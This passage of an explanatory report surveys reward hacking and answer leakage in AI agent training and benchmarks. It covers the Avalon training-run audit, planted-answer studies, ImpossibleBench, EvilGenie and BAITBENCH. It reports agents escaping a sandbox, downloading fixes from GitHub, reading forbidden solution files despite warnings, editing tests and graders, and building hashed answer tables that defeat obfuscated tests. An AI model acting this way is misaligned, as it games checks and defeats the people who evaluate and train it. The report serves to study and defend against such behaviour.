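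Restricting a model to an old copy of the web works less well for questions that were online before they became a benchmark. The MedQA questions, for example, come from medical board exams, and exam-preparation sites may have posted many of them years earlier. An old copy of the web would still contain those pages.

Choosing reputable sources does not solve this problem either. Wang and colleagues tested Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search curated collections such as PubMed, a database of medical research, more than ordinary web pages. It found no leaked answers on 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Anyone who builds a curated collection therefore has to check it against each benchmark.

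A small collection also makes searching too easy, because the agent has few irrelevant pages to get through, while a large one is expensive to build and hard to clean. A frozen copy also can't test whether an agent can find recent news. For that, Han and colleagues suggest questions whose correct answers change over time. An old answer key then becomes useless, much as shuffling the food and poison made a remembered pattern useless to the evolved networks, but someone has to keep the reference answers up to date.

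### Leaks that belong to a single run

Network restrictions also depend on the sandbox that enforces them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability escaped their sandbox and entered Hugging Face's systems. On METR's reading, they apparently did this more to learn how the scorer worked than to take answers.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that a benchmark's creators cannot guarantee that it is free of this kind of contamination, because whether an agent obtains an answer during a test depends on the agent, its tools and its network access at the time. The cases above support this argument. Gemini Deep Research and Valyu had very different leakage rates on the same MedQA questions, and Opus 4.6's rate on BrowseComp depended on whether it worked alone or in a team. A new benchmark offers no lasting protection, since an agent can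 retrieve the answers as soon as they go online, even if its training ended long before.

Angulo and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report, with each score, what network access the agent had, whether anyone cleaned the environment and reviewed the transcripts, and whether anything monitored the sandbox's boundary. They do not accept an instruction in the prompt as a control, because it works only if the system under test obeys it. Of 21 documents that described tests in which an agent could have acquired answers, only one fully stated its controls. That count is approximate, because the two people who classified the documents often disagreed about whether this kind of contamination was possible in a given test.

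## A training run audited across 147 environments

A model that exploits a leak during training earns reward for it and becomes more likely to do so again, whereas a leak in a test distorts a score. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for leaks throughout a large training run at the company General Reasoning. The run trained a language model to work in groups, in which a "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists. All the agents in a group run on the same model and share files and a message board. The run used 147 environments, covering software, finance, science, games and other work, on OpenReward, a platform for building and hosting such environments.

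Every agent in a group gets the same credit for the group's total reward. If one specialist downloads the answer, training reinforces both the download and whatever the other agents were doing.

The rules for choosing tasks would also have favored tasks with leaks. The model attempted each task 16 times, and the scheduler ranked tasks by how much the reward differed among those attempts, drawing the top task about twice as often as the second. A task that honest attempts always fail would rank higher if some attempts exploited a leak. The scheduler also selected environments more often when their average reward was changing quickly, as happens while a hack is spreading.

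### What the audit recorded

Zarov and colleagues checked the environments before training began, but they discovered many kinds of fault only during training, by reading what agents did. Every one to three days, they audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions, each a single attempt at a task. From each session, they extracted every tool result (its text, reward and metadata), every error and the reason the session ended. They then ran four kinds of check.

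- **Rules that should never break.** A session should have only one final result, nothing should count after it, and every reward should be a finite number.
- **Health.** The auditors measured how many sessions each environment lost to crashes and other technical failures.
- **Signatures of known hacks.** They searched commands and outputs for signs such as an agent opening the grader's files, reading Git history beyond the task's own commit, downloading from a code-hosting site, or running a script over all the test cases. They also looked for feedback that resembled a reference answer.
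- **Suspicious scores.** They looked for many sessions with exactly the same score. For the three best sessions in each environment, they also reconstructed the submitted work from the agent's edits and checked what it really did.

Searching for signatures finds only tricks that someone has already thought of. Examining scores can reveal new ones, but only if the scores are high or form a recognisable cluster. In one environment, agents had to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in web browsers. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended with a score of exactly 28.74. Their interpreters printed "error" for every input and scored 75% as high as the best legitimate program.

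The team confirmed each finding in the raw logs before acting on it. Over the whole run, it made 305 fixes in the repositories of 114 environments.

| Problem | Environments fixed |
|---|---|
| Feedback, metadata or error messages contained reference material | 60 |
| The solution was recoverable from files, history or the network, or the grader trusted files that the agent could change | 14 |
| A program that should have been new handed its work to an existing tool | 15 |
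| A program contained a table of saved outputs | 2 |
| A constant or trivial answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| Other faults in the reward, such as paying for the number of tool calls | 11 |

*Problems that Zarov and colleagues classify as reward hacks. An environment can appear in more than one row.*

Other fixes dealt with crashes, wrong grades and broken tasks, so 305 is not a count of leaks. The table also doesn't show how often agents used each fault. Because audit rounds came only about once a day, a leak could keep supplying rewards for some time before anyone noticed it.

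### Answers in the feedback

Environments often return feedback on a submission so that the model can correct its mistakes. In 60 of the 147 environments, the model received some form of the reference answer, most often through this feedback.

Sometimes the feedback revealed too much. In SWE-rebench V2, a public collection of bug-fixing tasks, every failed submission returned a list of the hidden tests and whether each had passed. The test names alone can help, because a name like "sunday_holiday_moves_to_monday" in the working-days task would show how to handle a case that the instructions leave open.

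In other environments, the answer was in the metadata, the extra information that software attaches to a result. A developer might include the reference answer there to make grading errors easier to investigate. If the software converts the whole result into text for the agent, the agent gets the answer too. The software also shows the agent error messages so that it can try again, and a message about a failed comparison may quote the value the grader expected.

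An agent has to find solution.py before it can copy it, but it receives feedback without searching. A model that has never looked for a leaked answer will therefore still receive one, and training can immediately begin to reward the model for using it. Telling the model not to look for answers would not help.

The repaired environments report only whether the submission was correct, its score and the relevant counts. Even a count can reveal answers if the agent can submit repeatedly. Suppose a task has forty yes-or-no questions and the environment returns the number correct. The agent can change one answer at a time and see whether the number rises or falls, so 41 submissions are enough to find all forty answers. In 48 environments, the team also adopted a software release that stops repeat submissions from earning a new grade in the same session. The team treated repeat grading as a fault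 in how sessions end, but the change also blocks this kind of guessing.

An agent that gets only a number as feedback has less to learn from when it makes an honest mistake. Programmers normally see which test failed and why.

### Solutions left in the files

Another 14 environments needed fixes for the second problem in the table. In several, the hidden tests were in a folder that the agent could open. The graders now copy the tests into a randomly named folder when the agent submits its work, and delete them afterwards.

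Several public collections of bug-fixing tasks had faults in their Git history. SWE-Gym and OpenSWE included later commits, as SWE-bench had. In the coding tasks that Xiaomi released with its MiMo model, 519 of 2,698 repositories still had the finished implementation on the main branch.

SWE-smith had a different fault. Its designers create tasks by adding bugs to working code, and in this case they had left each bug as an uncommitted change. The current commit still held the correct code, so deleting later commits would not have removed the answer. One Git command showed the agent what the bug had changed, and another restored the original.

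Zarov and colleagues now rebuild each repository so that the agent cannot reach anything later than the task's commit through other commits, the names that point to them or Git's log of recent positions. Other developers train on some of the same collections. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists SWE-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and SWE-smith among the sources for its coding model, although Reflection AI also removed later history from its copies. These faults make it more plausible that, as Gui explains, models search for leaked answers because they learned to in leaky training environments.

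Even after the history is cleaned, other files can preserve traces of the solution. *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives two examples from the training of Cursor's coding model, Composer. For some tasks, Cursor had an agent delete a feature from a working project, then asked the model to write the feature again. In one case, the deleted code had left a trace in the cache of a type checker, a tool that looks for mismatched kinds of data in a program. The cache stores information about each function so that the tool can run faster next time. Composer worked out the cache's format and recovered the deleted function's signature, which gives its name and inputs.

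Knowing the signature helps the model because hidden tests call a function by its name and with particular inputs, so a correct function with the wrong signature would fail. The model still has to write the function. In Cursor's other example, the model found compiled Java code and decompiled it into readable form to reconstruct the interface of an outside library. Cursor found both cases with agent-based monitoring tools but does not report how often such cases occurred.

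Reflection AI also made tasks by deleting features, and it guarded against such leftovers. It rebuilt caches and other generated files from the altered code, then scanned the environment for surviving copies of the deleted code or tests. It also had adversarial agents try to recover the solution and use it to pass. These agents can find a leak that nobody thought to scan for, but only if they are at least as resourceful as the model in training. Cursor noticed increasingly sophisticated workarounds as its model improved, so a task that was safe at the start of a run may not be safe at the end.

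### From the repository to GitHub

After the Avalon team cleaned the history in OpenSWE, it audited 66 sessions there. In 24 of them, the agents downloaded the project's repository or the changes in the pull request that fixed the bug from GitHub. Those sessions had an average reward of 0.58, against 0.05 for the other 42. They accounted for about 87% of all the reward in the sample, so training would quickly favor downloading.

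The comparison is observational, because nobody randomly assigned sessions to use GitHub. The difference of 0.53 overstates the download's effect if the sessions that fetched the fix involved easier tasks or more persistent agents, and understates it if agents turned to GitHub mainly when a task was hard. The 66 sessions may also cover only a handful of tasks, since the model attempted each task 16 times. Still, a reward more than ten times as high is hard to explain without the downloaded code, particularly as the agents had fetched the fix that the grader tested for.

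Zarov and colleagues attribute the downloads to the cleanup, saying that closing one route often moved the hack to another. That is likely, but they do not say how many sessions used GitHub before they cleaned the history. Some agents may have been using both routes all along, as with Poolside's model. In SWE-rebench V2, 11 of the 19 sessions with a perfect reward involved downloads from the network, so cleaning the repositories alone would have left more than half of the top rewards in doubt.

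Islo Labs' *reward-hack-bench* compares agents with and without network restrictions on only eight tasks, four from SWE-bench and four from Cybench. Each prompt includes a way to retrieve the published solution. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in every trial with an open network and in none with suitable network rules, which did not lower its honest success rate. This shows that network rules can block a known route without preventing honest work, at least on these tasks. The open-network trials do not show how often the model would cheat unprompted, because the prompts supply the shortcut.

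### Network rules for each task

The Avalon team switched off the network wherever it could. But many environments have to download a project and its dependencies during setup, and some machine-learning tasks need pre-trained models. For these, the team sent all traffic through a proxy, an intermediary server outside the sandbox, which applies a separate list of rules to each sandbox.

Each rule allows or denies a request based on its host (the server), path (the file or page on that server) and method (the type of request, such as reading or sending data). Task-specific rules come first, followed by ready-made rules for common package registries. The proxy refuses any request that no rule covers and tells the agent why, so the agent's tools fail at once instead of waiting for a reply.

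Allowing or blocking whole hosts would not be precise enough. Go programs, for example, usually get their dependencies from a public server, which can also supply any later version of the project the agent is supposed to repair, including the one with the fix. Blocking the server would prevent the agent from installing ordinary packages. The team therefore first denies the paths for the task's own project and its forks (copies under other owners), then allows the rest of the server. Similarly, in machine-learning environments, it allows model downloads from Hugging Face but blocks datasets.

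The rules can also change during a session. Setup runs with broader access, and the environment switches to the agent's rules before the agent's first command. The switch closes every existing connection, because a download that began during setup could otherwise continue under the old rules.

The proxy has to read encrypted requests to apply rules about paths. Reflection AI's sandboxes do this by installing the company's own security certificate, but software that accepts only one particular certificate will not work. Reflection AI can also redirect package requests to its own mirrors or to selected snapshots of a registry. A snapshot from before a bug fix would supply the old dependencies but not the release containing the fix. Cursor lacked this protection when it tested models on SWE-Bench Pro with the registries open.

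For tasks that require web search, Reflection AI combines a blocklist with a content filter that checks whether a page contains both the question and the answer, even if the wording differs slightly. The company doesn't report how many answer pages the filter misses.

### Existing programs presented as new ones

Some environments ask agents to build a large program from scratch in a particular programming language. The sandbox may already contain a program that does the same job, either as part of the operating system or among the tools the agent needs. Agents exploited this in several ways.

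One group had to write a Redis server, a kind of database, in Rust, but its Rust program did little except start a server written in Python. The team had meant to run each submission in a jail, which restricts what a program can do, but the jail had never worked in these sandboxes. When it failed to start, the grader ran the submission without it and gave no warning. In another environment, the agents copied a text-formatting library from the Go language's files into their own project and renamed it. One C compiler produced programs that called gcc, a widely used compiler already in the sandbox, to do the work.

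Zarov and colleagues concluded that watching a program run could not establish whether it was new, so they now inspect the agent's source code and how the program is built. For Rust, they ban "unsafe" code, which would let a program bypass their other checks, and reject programs that can start other programs. They allow only approved libraries and build everything offline with a fixed set of tools. They also remove Python from the environment and check the contents of each file for remaining copies, since an agent could run a copy under any name.

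### A table that passed every test

These checks do not stop an agent from putting saved answers in its own source code. In the C compiler environment, the agent could read the test programs but not the reference results, which were outside the sandbox. It was allowed to run gcc because its compiler needed parts of gcc to produce a finished program. The agent recreated the hidden results by running gcc on the test programs, then saved them in a table.

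The designers had expected agents to try a table. Before grading, the environment altered each test program by renaming its variables and changing the spacing, so that the text would no longer match a saved copy. For example, it might change

`int total = 3; return total + 4;`

to

`int n = 3;   return n + 4;`

The agent's compiler undid these changes before it searched the table. It removed spaces and comments and replaced every name with the same placeholder, so both programs became something like

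`int NAME = 3; return NAME + 4;`

It then calculated a hash, a short fingerprint of this text, and looked up the saved result for that hash. The table matched all 518 altered programs. This approach scored 1,247, while the best legitimate compiler scored 289.

The team next tried alterations that changed more than names and spaces. It wrote numbers in a different form, added unnecessary parentheses and inserted statements that did nothing. The example might then become

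`int n = 0x3; ; return (n + 4);`

which produces the same result but a different hash. With these changes, the table failed to find 98.6% of the programs.

An agent could adapt to this too by converting every number to the same form and deleting the extra parentheses and empty statements. Any change that preserves what a program does also preserves its correct result, so a saved answer remains useful as long as the agent can recognise the original program. The designer and the agent could keep adapting to each other for a long time.

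Zarov and colleagues call newly generated test programs the complete fix. If the environment creates a program only after the agent has submitted its compiler, the agent can't have run gcc on it and saved the result, so its compiler has to process the program itself. The generator must produce enough variety that the agent can't prepare for every likely program in advance. The grader also needs a reference compiler outside the sandbox to calculate the correct results, and the agent's compiler must not be able to call gcc during the test. Inspecting the source and build is still necessary, because new programs don't keep the agent from submitting someone else's compiler.

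### Grading work from a sandbox the agent controls

Agents in these environments had almost complete control of their sandboxes. They could replace system libraries, alter the grading files and modify the programs the environment used to check for changes. Agents also probed the underlying platform in 25 environments, but the auditors found no case of an agent obtaining credentials.

Zarov and colleagues therefore trust nothing inside the sandbox. They keep reference answers on a separate server and bring in the hidden tests only for grading. They enforce the network rules outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot edit them. The server also compares important files with a list made during setup. It uses the time the operating system last recorded a change to each file, because the agent can reset the ordinary modification date but not this one.

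The team rejected four simpler designs.

- **Relying on a jail or a separate grading sandbox.** Either can limit what a program does while it runs, but neither can detect a table of answers inside it.
- **Building and grading submissions on the server that holds the references.** This would make tampering with the sandbox pointless, but it would run the agent's code next to the answers, on a machine with network access that every session shares.
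- **Checking that the checking tools are genuine.** The agent controls the sandbox in which this second check would have to run, so it could interfere with that check as well.
- **Refusing to grade whenever the jail fails.** An agent could then break the jail on purpose and end the session without a grade, for example when it was likely to get a low one.

In the final design, some checks use ordinary programs inside the sandbox to list files and inspect submissions. An agent could hide its changes by replacing several of these programs in a coordinated way. The team has not seen an agent do this, and expects that searching the command logs, which it keeps outside the sandbox, would reveal it.

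Reflection AI grades bug fixes in a separate environment. It transfers only the agent's code changes there, not any system tools the agent altered. It originally graded command-line tasks in the agent's own environment, but moved the grader out because that was too easy to hack. A separate environment prevents many kinds of tampering, but a bug fix that the agent copied rather than wrote still passes.

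Reflection AI's second line of defense is a language model that judges every bug fix that passes the tests. This judge checks the final code changes and can detect a hard-coded output or an altered test. But a fix copied from GitHub is a good fix, and the changes alone don't show that it was copied. Reflection AI also monitors the written reasoning of the model being trained for signs of hacking. That reasoning might reveal where the code came from, but it isn't used to set the reward. Removing the leaked fix from the environment is therefore still important, even when a judge reviews every success.

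### Honest work that fails the checks

Strict checks can also reject legitimate work. In 23 environments, the Avalon team had to correct checks that blocked legitimate programs, or graders and output limits that hid results from the agents. The team reports only this combined total, so checks may have blocked legitimate programs in fewer than 23 environments.

Such mistakes waste a lot of compute when up to nine agents share a rollout, which could last just over five hours by the end of training. They can also distort what the model learns. Developers can discard or rerun a session that crashes, but if a check wrongly gives honest work a zero, training treats the zero as a real result. A check that tended to reject large programs, for instance, would teach the model to write small ones. It would also lower the average reward for honest work, making it relatively more rewarding to exploit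 any remaining leak.

To limit this harm, Zarov and colleagues first test a new check on recorded sessions. Warnings from checks on running programs do not affect the grade. When a check blocks a submission, the environment evaluates it again on the next attempt, so one mistaken result does not spoil the rest of the session. The network proxy has a similar trial mode that records the requests a new rule would refuse but lets them through.

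If Reflection AI's judge does not respond after several tries, the system can fail the whole rollout, so that no unreviewed success earns a reward. The Avalon team, by contrast, chose to continue grading when a jail fails. The two choices are compatible because the judge runs outside the agent's sandbox, and an agent can break a jail inside its own sandbox much more easily than it can interrupt a separate service.

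Reflection AI also discarded tasks in which it found hacks. Its filters for quality and difficulty reduced a pool of several million tasks to nearly one million. Removing a faulty task avoids a complicated check that might reject honest work, but it is practical only for a developer with plenty of other tasks. Zarov and colleagues instead repaired most of theirs and plan to release corrected versions of the popular public environments.

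## Experiments that plant the answer within reach

An audit like the Avalon team's shows which leaks agents used, but not how often they noticed a leak and left it alone. Some researchers therefore put an answer into the environment themselves and record which agents open it.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) develops this method for text-based games such as Wordle. Software placed between the agent and the game monitors every action. Each hack is defined as a function h(observation, action), which equals 1 if the action triggers a planted shortcut, such as reading a hidden file with the solution, and 0 otherwise. A game counts as hacked if h equals 1 at any step, so no person or language model has to judge the transcript.

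The access log gives only a lower bound on the rate of hacking. If 16 of 100 agents open the planted file and five others take the answer from a leftover cache that nobody knew about, the log shows 16%, although the true rate is 21%. *BenchShield* (2026), a proposal for monitoring benchmark software, adds that a run may stay within every declared boundary and still exploit a weak scoring rule, which an access log would also miss. The bound applies only to the environment with the planted file, because agents might hack less in the original tasks, where the answer is harder to find or absent.

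### A folder of solutions in 89 tasks

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 command-line tasks from a revised version of Terminal-Bench. They gave each environment an "admin" folder containing the reference solution and the hidden tests, and a monitor recorded every read or write of those files.

Five models attempted every task under five prompts, and 2,183 of the 2,225 rollouts finished. One prompt was the original task description. A second, the vague warning, said the environment might include a "hacking vulnerability" that the agent should avoid, and a third, the leak warning, mentioned an "information leak" instead. Of the remaining two, one banned access to files with solutions or tests, and the other named the admin folder and banned reading it.

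| Model | No warning | Vague warning | Leak warning | Ban on solution and test files | Ban on the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| All five | 36.1% | 26.0% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 4.1% |

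*Share of finished rollouts in which the agent accessed a planted file. The last row pools the counts for the five models.*

The vague warning roughly halved the rate for every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's rate rose by 12 points, which could be chance with fewer than 90 rollouts per prompt, but the warning didn't help. In one rollout, Gemini's reasoning addressed whether using the planted solution might be the exploit mentioned in the warning, and classified doing so as valid problem-solving.

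Roth and colleagues consider the vague warning the most realistic of the four, because a designer who does not know about a leak cannot describe it. A designer who knows enough to ban the admin folder could delete it instead. The ban on solution and test files is more useful in practice, since it works even when no one knows where the files are, and it reduced the overall rate to 2.3%. The ban would not cover other kinds of leaks, such as a later version of the project on the web.

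Naming the folder also left room for interpretation. GLM-5.2 ran the solution and test scripts, then reasoned that the prompt had forbidden reading them but not running them. Gemini copied a file from the test folder into its own folder. It accessed the planted files in 14 rollouts under this ban and in 6 under the ban on solution and test files. The more specific rule did not work better, though the counts are too small to show that it works worse.

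### Whether opening the folder broke a rule

The admin folder also contained a notice explaining that the solutions were there to confirm that each task was solvable, and that the tests ran after an agent submitted its work. Roth and colleagues describe the notice as indicating that agents should not explore the folder, but the text they print includes no such instruction. With the original prompt, agents had no explicit instruction to stay out, though they might infer that the files were not meant for them.

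In one of these unwarned rollouts, Claude Opus 5 was asked to write a program that extracts data from a compiled file. It opened the tests, which contained a complete reference implementation. In its final report, the model said that it had read the file and matched its own program to the reference. It offered to "redo it without that file" if the user had wanted the task solved that way. The monitor recorded this as a hack, as it would have if the model had copied the reference secretly.

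That is reasonable for measuring ability but harsh for judging conduct, since the model broke no stated rule and told the user what it had done. Researchers disagree about what counts as hacking, and a study of channels for reporting loopholes excludes reading the tests. The 36.1% in the first column is therefore a lower bound on the share of rollouts with compromised scores, but not on the share in which an agent disobeyed.

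The rollouts with a warning in the prompt are easier to judge. In one, Opus 5 had to crack an archive's password and was told not to exploit an information leak. Its own attempt was too slow, so it opened the reference solution to learn which method to use. It described this as different from taking the answer, but it still got help that the prompt had ruled out.

### Hard tasks and early looks

Agents opened the planted files more often on harder tasks. Roth and colleagues sorted the tasks by how long honest solutions took on average, and counted tasks that no model solved as hard. Long rollouts give an agent more time to come across the folder, which could explain part of the pattern. But half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the rollout, so many agents opened the files while exploring and not as a last resort. (They base this on 160 rollouts with the vague warning, although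 their table lists only 113 with a hack under that prompt.)

The study of text-based games varied difficulty directly, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, and models generally hacked more when the games were harder. Three models also played ten games of Wordle in a row with the earlier games kept in memory. They often played several games before first reading the hidden solution, but after that they almost always read it again. Roth and colleagues therefore call hacking "addictive". A simpler explanation is that an agent that has found the file no longer has to look for it.

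### Hardening a whole environment

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares environments with and without several restrictions. In its 24 kinds of task, agents process data, search server logs, speed up programs or rebuild datasets from fragments. Thaman used fixed rules to detect exploits in the record of each run. In a manual check, Thaman agreed with 47 of 50 flags and found no missed exploits in 50 unflagged runs.

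In one task, the agent had to search a 50-megabyte log and list the identifiers of certain requests, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 found an index file belonging to the grader that already contained the identifiers, and copied them in two steps. Thaman says that the benchmark copies common practice and that nobody planted exploits in it. But the ordinary version includes decoy files, which the hardened version removes, so some of the opportunities to cheat seem deliberate.

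Exploit rates for the 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with o3 at 11.8%. These rates also cover tampering, skipped steps and other exploits, and only about a quarter of the exploits involved leaked information.

DeepSeek-V3, which shares its architecture and initial training with R1-Zero, had a rate of just 0.6%. V3 then learned mainly by imitating examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. The gap, which appeared in all four task families, would be expected if reinforcement learning makes rare exploits common, but it could also mean that V3 learned restraint from its examples. Thaman treats the comparison as observational because the two models differ in all their later training.

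The hardened version combined four measures, which Thaman also tested one at a time.

| Measure | What changed | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.5% |
| Less file access | The agent sees only the inputs for the current step, which it cannot change, plus folders for its output and rough work. The grader's index files and the decoys are gone. | 4.1% |
| Protected grading | The grader runs outside the sandbox, rejects output in the wrong format, and keeps its own files and the task description read-only. | 3.8% |
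| Checks on each step | The grader recalculates parts of the intermediate work or asks for logs from a tool it supplied. | 4.4% |
| Random markers | File names vary between runs, or files carry a random code that later results must include. | 5.2% |
| All four | | 0.8% |

Together, the measures cut exploits from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, a relative reduction of 87.7%. Task success went from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference well within chance. This is encouraging, but a large drop was unlikely because exploits were rare to begin with. Even if every prevented exploit had turned a success into a failure, success would have fallen by only about six points.

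The individual results also suggest little displacement, meaning that agents did not readily switch to another exploit when one was closed. If they had, each measure would have achieved little alone, and the combination would have achieved far more than the sum. Instead, the four separate cuts add up to 8.5 points, more than the 6.5 available, so different measures must have blocked some of the same exploits. But nobody was training these models on the benchmark, so they had no chance to learn a replacement exploit through reward.

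The exact figures call for some caution. The models' separately reported rates average 4.6%, not 6.5%, perhaps because the two figures cover different mixtures of tasks. Part of the improvement also follows directly from removing the index file, because the log cannot record an agent reading a file that no longer exists. Agents did exploit less, but the improvement doesn't show that they had become less willing to.

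Results on Thaman's harder tasks suggest that the models are still willing to take shortcuts. Honest solutions took a median of 23 steps, compared with 12 on the standard tasks. R1-Zero's exploit rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3% and o3's from 11.8% to 19.6%, while the two Claude models with no exploits on the standard tasks reached 1.8% and 1.2%. In replicator equation terms, honest work had become less rewarding while the shortcuts were as rewarding as before. The harder tasks also contain more decoys, so the longer solutions may not explain the whole increase.

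### Separate locks for the scoring code and the data

Thaman's combined result does not show whether protecting the grader would also protect the data. Atinafu and Cohen tested the two protections separately in machine-learning tasks. Their lock on the scoring code lets the agent edit its own copy but calculates the official score with a clean copy stored elsewhere. Their lock on the data returns an error whenever the training program tries to open the held-out test files. They then ran scripted attacks that always tried both to alter the score and to read the test data.

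| Protection | Altered the score | Read the test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Scoring code locked | 0% | 100% |
| Data locked | 100% | 0% |
| Both locked | 0% | 0% |

*Success rates of scripted attacks, in 120 attempts per row with each of two models. The results were identical for both.*

Each lock stopped one attack completely and had no effect on the other, as expected from the influence diagram. The attacks were scripted, so the table shows only whether the locks stop them, not what agents choose to do.

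Agents that weren't following a script often edited the scoring code but never tried to open the test data. This result doesn't justify leaving the data unlocked, because the models were TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, both small and dated by 2026. Much stronger models opened the admin folder in a third of the attempts where they weren't warned. The data lock may also be incomplete, because Atinafu and Cohen's monitoring can miss a file that the training program opens through a second program.

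### Why two benchmarks disagree

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2026) also measures cheating without a judge, but it plants a contradiction instead of an answer. The task might be to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, while one of the tests passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. The prompt includes instructions to follow the description and to stop and explain if a test is wrong. An agent that passes that test must therefore have broken the instructions, for example by editing the test or adding a special case for 7.

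*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gives an agent one of 154 difficult programming puzzles, most of which have an honest solution, and a folder with test cases and their expected outputs. The agent may read these files, but hard-coding the outputs or altering the tests counts as hacking. *EvilGenie* uses extra tests outside the folder, a check for edited files and language-model judges to look for hacks, and people review the suspicious cases.

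Roth and colleagues ran both benchmarks on four of their five models, leaving out Gemini. Each cheated on 78 to 100% of the *ImpossibleBench* tasks but on at most 2% of the *EvilGenie* tasks. GLM-5.2, which had opened the admin folder most often of the four, cheated least on *ImpossibleBench*.

The benchmarks differ in how much incentive they give a model to cheat and in what they count as cheating. An agent cannot pass an *ImpossibleBench* task honestly, so it must either cheat or fail, whereas a capable model can usually just solve the puzzle in *EvilGenie*. Reading the tests counts as a hack in the admin-folder experiment but is allowed in *EvilGenie*. When nearly every model scores close to zero or close to 100%, small differences also decide the ranking.

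How acceptable a shortcut seems may also depend on the setting. Gabor and colleagues found nine ambiguous problems in *EvilGenie*, most of them puzzles with several correct answers of which the tests accept only one. Three commercial coding agents each hacked at most 2.1% of the 145 clear problems, but 22 to 44% of the ambiguous ones. GPT-5 hacked four of the nine and Claude Sonnet 4 hacked three, while their rates on similar puzzles in *ImpossibleBench* were around 0% and 5% respectively. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models hard-code a correct alternative more readily than a wrong answer. The higher overall rates in *EvilGenie* are better evidence for this than the reversed ranking of the two models, since only one problem separates them there.

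Results from the text-based games also suggest that there is no single ranking of the models. GPT-5.4 never read the hidden solution, but it exploited a planted programming bug in 28% of its attempts. GLM-5.1 read the solution in 10% of attempts and its opponent's private instructions in 60%.

*ImpossibleBench* also tests how restricting access affects legitimate performance. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks, presumably because they could no longer check their work. Making the tests readable but not editable restored those scores. Read-only access reduced cheating most in models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it did not stop agents from adding special cases to their programs.

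### Where warnings work and where they don't

In *ImpossibleBench*, the wording of the prompt greatly affected how often models cheated on programming puzzles with contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time when the prompt only forbade changing the tests, but 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. The same change lowered o3's rate from above 85% to 33%. On larger bug-fixing tasks, a similar change lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

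Besides prohibiting something, the successful prompt gave the agent another acceptable way to finish, which a warning about an unknown leak does not. This may partly explain why the prompt worked, while a request not to cheat had no measurable effect in METR's experiment with o3.

Warnings had little effect in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), where the shortcut is part of the data that the agent has to use. If the task is to predict how much customers will spend, and the same customers appear in both the training data and the public test data, the agent can look up each customer's past spending and predict the average. This scores well on the public test but fails on a hidden set of new customers.

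Seven agents took such shortcuts in 60.2% of runs without a warning and 54.0% with one, even though the warning named this kind of overlap. With the warning, GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it made no difference. It is debatable whether all the shortcuts taken without a warning were hacking, since averaging a returning customer's purchases is sensible if the same customers will come back.

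An access log cannot show whether an agent hacked the reward in these cases, because the agents have to read the training data. Prasad and colleagues used two language models as judges and gave them the hidden-set scores. The judges also passed some runs in which a log would have shown forbidden access. In a task with random labels, agents often read test labels that the instructions had put off limits and used them to choose between models. The judges' rules did not count this alone as reward hacking, and the judges flagged only 16.3% of those runs.

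The designer can close the leak in the customer task by splitting the data by customer, so that no customer appears in both the training data and the test data. Deleting a file would not close it.

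## Answers already stored in the model

Splitting the customers works because the agent first sees the data during the task. But a language model may already have the answer in its weights, and restricting its access to files or networks won't remove it.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in training data. In the influence diagram, it creates a path from the reference answer through the model's weights to the agent's decision. The model can use this path without running a suspicious command, so a record of its actions often shows nothing unusual.

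Reward can strengthen recall as it strengthens copying, when attempts that use a remembered fix pass more often than the others.

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to infer what a model has memorized from its behavior. StarCoder, an open coding model, has public training data. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) cites a study that compared this data with SWE-bench Verified and reported 10.6% leakage.

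### Files and fixes that models know by heart

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic a bug report and the project's name, and asked which file needed to change. The models could not see the code or a list of file names. An answer was correct if the original fix had changed that file.

In a second test, the researchers deleted the functions that the original fix had changed and asked models to write them again without a specification. They then measured how many of the five-token sequences in each model's code also occurred in the original.

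| Source of the tasks | Named a correct file | Highest overlap with the original code |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% | 34.9% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 57–71% | 28.7% |
| Newer bugs in the same projects | 50–68% | 18.2% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | below 53% | 13.9% |

Some bug reports mention the faulty file, but the pattern remained when Liang and colleagues left those reports out. The other seven projects include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, which are so widely used that the models had probably been trained on their code too.

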